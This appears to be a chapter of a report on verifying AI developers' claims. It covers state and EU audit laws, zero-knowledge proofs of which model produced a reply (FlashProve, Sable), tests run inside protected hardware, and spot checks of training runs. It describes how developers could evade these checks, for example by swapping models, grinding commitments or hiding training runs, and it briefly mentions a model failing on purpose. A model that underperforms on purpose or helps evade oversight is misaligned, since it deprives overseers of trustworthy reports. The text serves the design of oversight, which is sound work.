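The most serious objection is that an audit could make people feel safer than they should. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, because the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less. An AAL-1 auditor might write that she found no evidence of a certain danger in three weeks of testing, which an advertisement might shorten to "independently audited". Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its assurance level, what it left out and why. A company could publish a shorter version,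 with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

They also want findings to lapse automatically when the company makes an important change, but there is no agreement yet on which changes count as important. Certificates would last less than a week if every small update cancelled them. But if only a new model did, a company could remove a safeguard and keep its certificate.

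### What the laws and pledges require

Audits work best if every leading developer has to have them, because otherwise only the careful companies bear the cost. Market pressure can't easily influence a developer that has no customers. Existing laws, however, mostly require disclosure rather than audits.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required outside audits. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 impose similar duties, and SB 315 also requires annual audits from 2028.

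In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains both. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register with the state. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank for auditors, called the independent verification organisation.

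The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who sign it must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, if they can find any. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

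President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the pledge provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

A dash in the table marks a detail that the accounts cited here leave out.

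| Text | Duty | Outside auditor | Publication | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | Promised | – | None | Signed September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Not required | Frameworks and model reports; summaries of risk from internal use go only to the state | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
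| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet rules on independence | Registered, if a company wants an audit | Details about the auditor | Removal from the registry, referral for prosecution | Registry by December 2027; compulsory from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | State-approved, voluntary | – | Auditor can lose its approval | Criteria by May 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not required | Safety frameworks | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
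| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | Required | – | – | Audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment and outside evaluation | Required of signatories, if they can find one | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

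The accord could mean very little. A company might hire an accounting firm to confirm that its new committee had met, and claim to have kept its word. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the approach that the executives endorsed in Washington as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. But a public promise may later matter in court. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about how closely it supervised its tests, and a broken pledge would be useful evidence in a similar case.

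SB 53 carries penalties, but according to CalMatters it requires companies to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under the law. In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked experts to consider adding such incidents to the reporting requirement, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

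AB 1405 has fairly strict rules on independence. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was responsible for the matter under audit at the same company. They must also keep their records for ten years. But the law covers only audits of controls that state law requires, so it might not cover a group that checks, for example, a developer's voluntary claims about biological weapons.

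SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts will have to decide what this means, and if they gave much weight to shallow audits, companies would buy those.

Mondaq gives two deadlines for the auditor registry, May and December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* supports the December date and gives May as the deadline for the SB 813 criteria.

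### Military work

Outsiders would learn little from these laws about how armed forces use AI. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer with a Pentagon contract must still publish its safety framework under SB 53, but California could not use the law to find out whether Claude had suggested a target in Iran. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The reported terms of the White House accord cover the companies' own controls, not their customers' conduct.

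Brundage and colleagues propose using government purchasing to require audits, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. This could settle some questions that now end up in court. For example, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether the company could alter Claude after delivery, which an auditor might have settled before anyone signed a contract. The approach works less well for the military's own conduct, because a buyer has much less reason to pay an outsider to check whether it is breaking its promises than to check whether a product is reliable.

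### California's November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations requested in his September order. Their central proposal is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, with mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers, also co-wrote the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

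Several proposals address the objections to audits. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. METR takes no fees and still feels this pressure, so changing who pays auditors would not be enough. Having the state assign auditors could remove the pressure if the law also guaranteed them access.

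The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to the pooled fund that Brundage and colleagues describe. The surcharge would leave auditors as dependent on their clients as before and make each audit slightly more expensive.

One proposal would make developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A shorter deadline helps only once a company has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Another proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Outsiders would then regularly get a figure on a subject where Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, though someone would have to check it.

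State officials could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its successors. All of this still needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the state does not have to publish its criteria for approved auditors until May 2027 or open its registry until December 2027. If the legislature moves as fast as Becerra hopes, California may require audits before it has decided who is qualified to do them.

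## Cryptographic and hardware methods of checking claims

Human auditors have to see a developer's secrets to check them, and developers trust few people with that access. Cryptography and special hardware can let an outsider check some claims without seeing the secrets behind them. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which model wrote a reply, to run an agreed test inside a sealed chip, and to check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it.

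### Proving which model wrote a reply

A customer who sends a question to a hosted model can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money without the customer noticing, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or compressing the weights more than it advertised. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, because the model on sale may not be the one they tested.

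The developer first publishes a hash of its weights as a commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file changes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so the published hash commits the developer to one set of weights while revealing practically nothing about them. But outsiders can't compute the hash because they don't have the weights. The developer also has to prove that the model behind the hash produced a particular reply.

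A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Running a model involves a very long list of additions, multiplications and table look-ups. The developer's computer records every intermediate result, encodes the record as polynomials (formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1), and commits to their values at a great many points. The rules that link one step to the next become an equation between polynomials.

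If the record breaks a rule anywhere, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so even one wrong multiplication makes the two sides disagree on at least 99.9% of a million points. An outsider who checks one random point has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the error, and one who checks four has at most a 1 in a trillion chance. Real systems use other numbers. The developer mixes random values into the record beforehand, so the few values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

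On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

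Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the developer must do it again after roughly 16 million requests.

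Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

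Proofs still take too much computation to produce for every reply. Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. A provider could instead prove a random sample of requests. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time it spends processing text. Somebody else would have to choose the sample after the provider had replied. Otherwise, the provider could use the right model only for the requests it expected to prove.

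### The model that runs and the model in the proof

A more basic problem is that FlashProve proves a slightly different computation from the one companies run. It needs exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that floating-point results change with the software, the shape of the batch of requests, and the order in which a chip adds numbers. Most of these differences are tiny, but even a tiny one can change a word in the model's output, which can change every word after it.

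FlashProve's whole-number model and the ordinary 16-bit model differed on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. So if a company ran its model in the ordinary way, a failed proof would not show that it had cheated.

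By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's first choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither mode checks random sampling, which is how chatbots usually choose their words. A reply that someone has cut short also still passes the check.

Two preprints from November make different compromises. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which built a rival system called Sable, and Song is an independent researcher. Both have an interest in pointing out FlashProve's weaknesses.

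| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main tests | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| What the proof covers | One token by default, from a whole-number version of the model | Every token, the random choices and the end of the reply, from a whole-number version | A random sample of the ordinary floating-point computation |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes, but not the model's architecture | No | By design, though part of the argument for this is unfinished |
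| Proof size | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |
| Cost | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM | 41 to 50 times the time of its own engine, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 450 seconds of GPU time in the main test |

To address the rounding problem, Solberg proposes that companies serve the whole-number model to customers. This model loses some accuracy. On two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals, but its version of a third was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

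Song's method would leave the company's software unchanged and tolerate small rounding errors, but its guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that the cheating providers are likely to try, such as swapping in a cheaper model, would affect far more than half of it. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

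Outsiders also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to show that a slow reference checker accepts only what it should. A faster checker gave the same results on every test but has no such proof, and Anthropic warns that its paper, its Lean version and its working code may not match exactly. No one has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. That gap matters less for catching cheating, because a sound checker rejects a false proof regardless of who made it, but a bug in the generator could leak the weights.

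### From one reply to a test score

Before FlashProve, researchers had applied similar proofs to benchmark results. The developer commits to its weights, runs a published test and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then confirm that the committed model got, say, 40 of 100 questions right. If a customer later receives a reply with a proof for the same commitment, she knows the reply came from the model with that score.

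FlashProve is already fast enough for a multiple-choice quiz, where each answer can be a single token. A quiz of 1,000 questions that each filled the 1,024-token limit would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one H100, and the proofs would total about 19 GB. Outsiders would learn more from a simulated cyber attack, but that involves far more text than FlashProve can handle.

A proved score doesn't show that the test was the right one, or that the developer kept the questions out of the training data. The developer could also have run ten models and published only the best or most harmless result. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to one model and one test before running anything.

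According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want this proof, because it would reveal whether an employee or intruder had tampered with a model. However, Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its Claude services, and that FlashProve is described in its code repository as an unmaintained research artefact.

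Even if every public reply came with a valid proof, the developer could have a more capable model that only its staff use. The proof also doesn't cover the separate filters around the model. When Anthropic ran contractors' chats with its bioweapon filters off, every reply could still have had a valid proof. A proof attached to a summary of satellite images wouldn't show whether the summary was for a farmer or for an army choosing targets.

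### Running an agreed test inside protected hardware

Some evaluators can't publish their questions, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. The most extreme case is a government agency with classified questions about nuclear weapons. Protected hardware offers a way to run the questions on the model without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. Its processors encrypt their working memory, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it.

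1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a short test program, and both read its code.
2. The evaluator encrypts her questions, the developer encrypts its weights, and both upload the results to the machine.
3. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the hardware attestation.
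4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. If they match, each side sends its decryption key to that processor only.
5. The program hashes the weights, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. It releases the score with the hashes of the weights and the questions, and nothing else.

The result ties one score to one model and one set of questions. If the developer later changed the weights, outsiders could see that the score no longer applied, provided they could learn the hash of the model on sale. The two methods therefore complement each other, with protected hardware used for the test and provable inference for the product.

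The hardware method takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the model normally and only has to sign a statement. Encryption usually slows large models by a few percent. Cloud companies already rent out such machines, mostly to customers who want to keep their data private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar tools, but for protecting model weights and users' data rather than for letting outsiders check claims.

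This method is faster, but it requires outsiders to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song points out that an attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's secret keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some leading developers use heavily. The developer may also keep the machine in its own building. These chips protect best against network intruders, and much less well against an owner who can open the case and attach equipment to the circuit board. For a serious test, the machine should probably be kept at a neutral site or under a seal that both sides can inspect.

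A test that releases only a score also hides much of what a good evaluator would notice. Nobody gets to read the answers, so nobody would see that the model had refused a third of the questions or seemed to be failing on purpose. The program has to mark every answer itself, which is easy for a quiz. But marking a long plan for a laboratory experiment would require a second model, and nobody could see its mistakes. The two sides could agree to release a random tenth of the answers to a person they both trust, though this brings back some of the problems the hardware was supposed to avoid.

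An attestation can't show that the questions were good either. It also describes only the machine that produced it, so it gives no information about models running on other machines.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Outsiders have to look at training to find out whether another model exists. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check whether the training of large models follows rules such as a cap on computing power or a ban on training data about computer break-ins. The proposal assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, and that may have the resources of a government hacking team.

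In Shavit's design, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. When inspectors find a snapshot on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then check together whether the training described in the transcript would have produced that snapshot. They can do this with hashes and secure procedures, so the inspectors don't need to see the data or the model.

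Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat random parts of it. Suppose the developer saved its model often enough to divide the run into 10,000 segments. An inspector picks segment 4,217 at random, loads the model saved at its start, trains it on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the model saved at its end. If the developer had declared news articles but trained on virology protocols, the two models would differ.

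If a share f of the segments is false, one random check misses the deception with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, so:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false segment. Reaching 95% takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of segments that are false, so it would take about 3,000 checks if only 0.1% were false.

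In the example, 300 checks means repeating 3% of the run. If the original took 10,000 chips 100 days, an inspector with 1,000 chips would need about a month, which a government could afford. But the formula gives every segment equal weight, and a developer might need only a few to teach a model something dangerous. If one segment in 10,000 was false, 300 checks would catch it about 3% of the time. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because its encoding spreads one false step across nearly all the points an outsider might check. However, existing proofs cover only running models or lightly adjusting them, not a full training run of a leading model.

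### What the 95% assumes

The developer must commit to every segment before the inspector chooses which to check. Otherwise it could wait for the choice and prepare an honest version of only that segment. It must also be unable to predict or influence the choice. In Song's system for checking replies, no inspector is present when the developer makes a proof, so the system derives the random choices from a hash of the developer's own commitment. A dishonest developer can therefore influence the choices by trying slightly different commitments until the choices miss the false parts.

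If half of the computation were false, a cheat with one attempt would pass 40 checks about once in a trillion times. To get the same protection against a cheat with 2^64 attempts, Song needs 105 checks in each of three categories. An inspector who picks the segments herself after the developer has committed avoids most of this extra work.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If checks recognised only half of the false segments they examined, the chance of detection in the main example would fall from 95% to about 78%. Because of floating-point arithmetic, an honest developer's segment may not give exactly the same result when rerun. An inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences to avoid accusing honest developers, but may then miss a subtle deception. If 1% of honest segments failed the check, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms.

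Above all, these checks depend on the developer having declared every run. If it declares one run honestly and hides another, every declared segment is true, and no number of checks on those segments will detect the hidden run.

This is why Shavit's inspectors start with the chips rather than the declared runs. By the same formula, if a company has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret run, inspectors who check 300 random chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run, assuming each of those 1,000 had saved a snapshot. If the secret run used only 100 chips, the chance falls to about 26%. The inspectors also need a complete list of the company's chips, because a sample can't include chips missing from the list. Shavit therefore wants governments to track AI chips from the factory onwards.

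Shavit admitted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The method would not detect small training runs or stop anyone from copying a model after a large one. Shavit offered it as a design with several unsolved problems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a later proposal, sets out a reference architecture for parties with little trust in each other. It expects a search for flaws in the design before anyone attacks a version in the laboratory.

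A successful check would show that the developer trained its model as declared and, if the list of chips was complete, that it probably did no other large training run in the past few months. It would not show that the model was safe or that the rule was sensible. Shavit noted in 2023 that researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, which makes it hard to choose a cap on computing power.

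### The comparison with arms control

Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, just as AI chips can train a useful model or a dangerous one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect it. Shavit credits this system with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. But it has had the same weakness as the formula. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

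The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a better comparison for published safety reports, because both rely on declarations but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their weapons and many of their civilian chemical plants. A permanent organisation in The Hague routinely inspects the declared sites. Any member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site in another country, although none ever has. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

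The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have been expected to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody routinely visits to check. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined and left it out of its declarations. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets at risk. AI developers now raise the same concern about trade secrets.

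Most published safety reports resemble declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, because the developer describes its own work and usually nobody has the right to inspect it. Routine inspections would bring AI closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would not guarantee complete declarations. Syria joined that convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, yet inspectors spent years finding gaps in its declarations.

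The two treaties also differed for practical reasons. A chemical weapons programme needs large plants and tonnes of material, while a biological one can start from a vial in an ordinary-looking laboratory. AI has features of both. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and enough electricity for a town, which inspectors can find. But the finished model is a file. The compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick that Anthropic used for FlashProve is roughly 200 GB and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so inspectors would have to find a forbidden model before somebody copied it.
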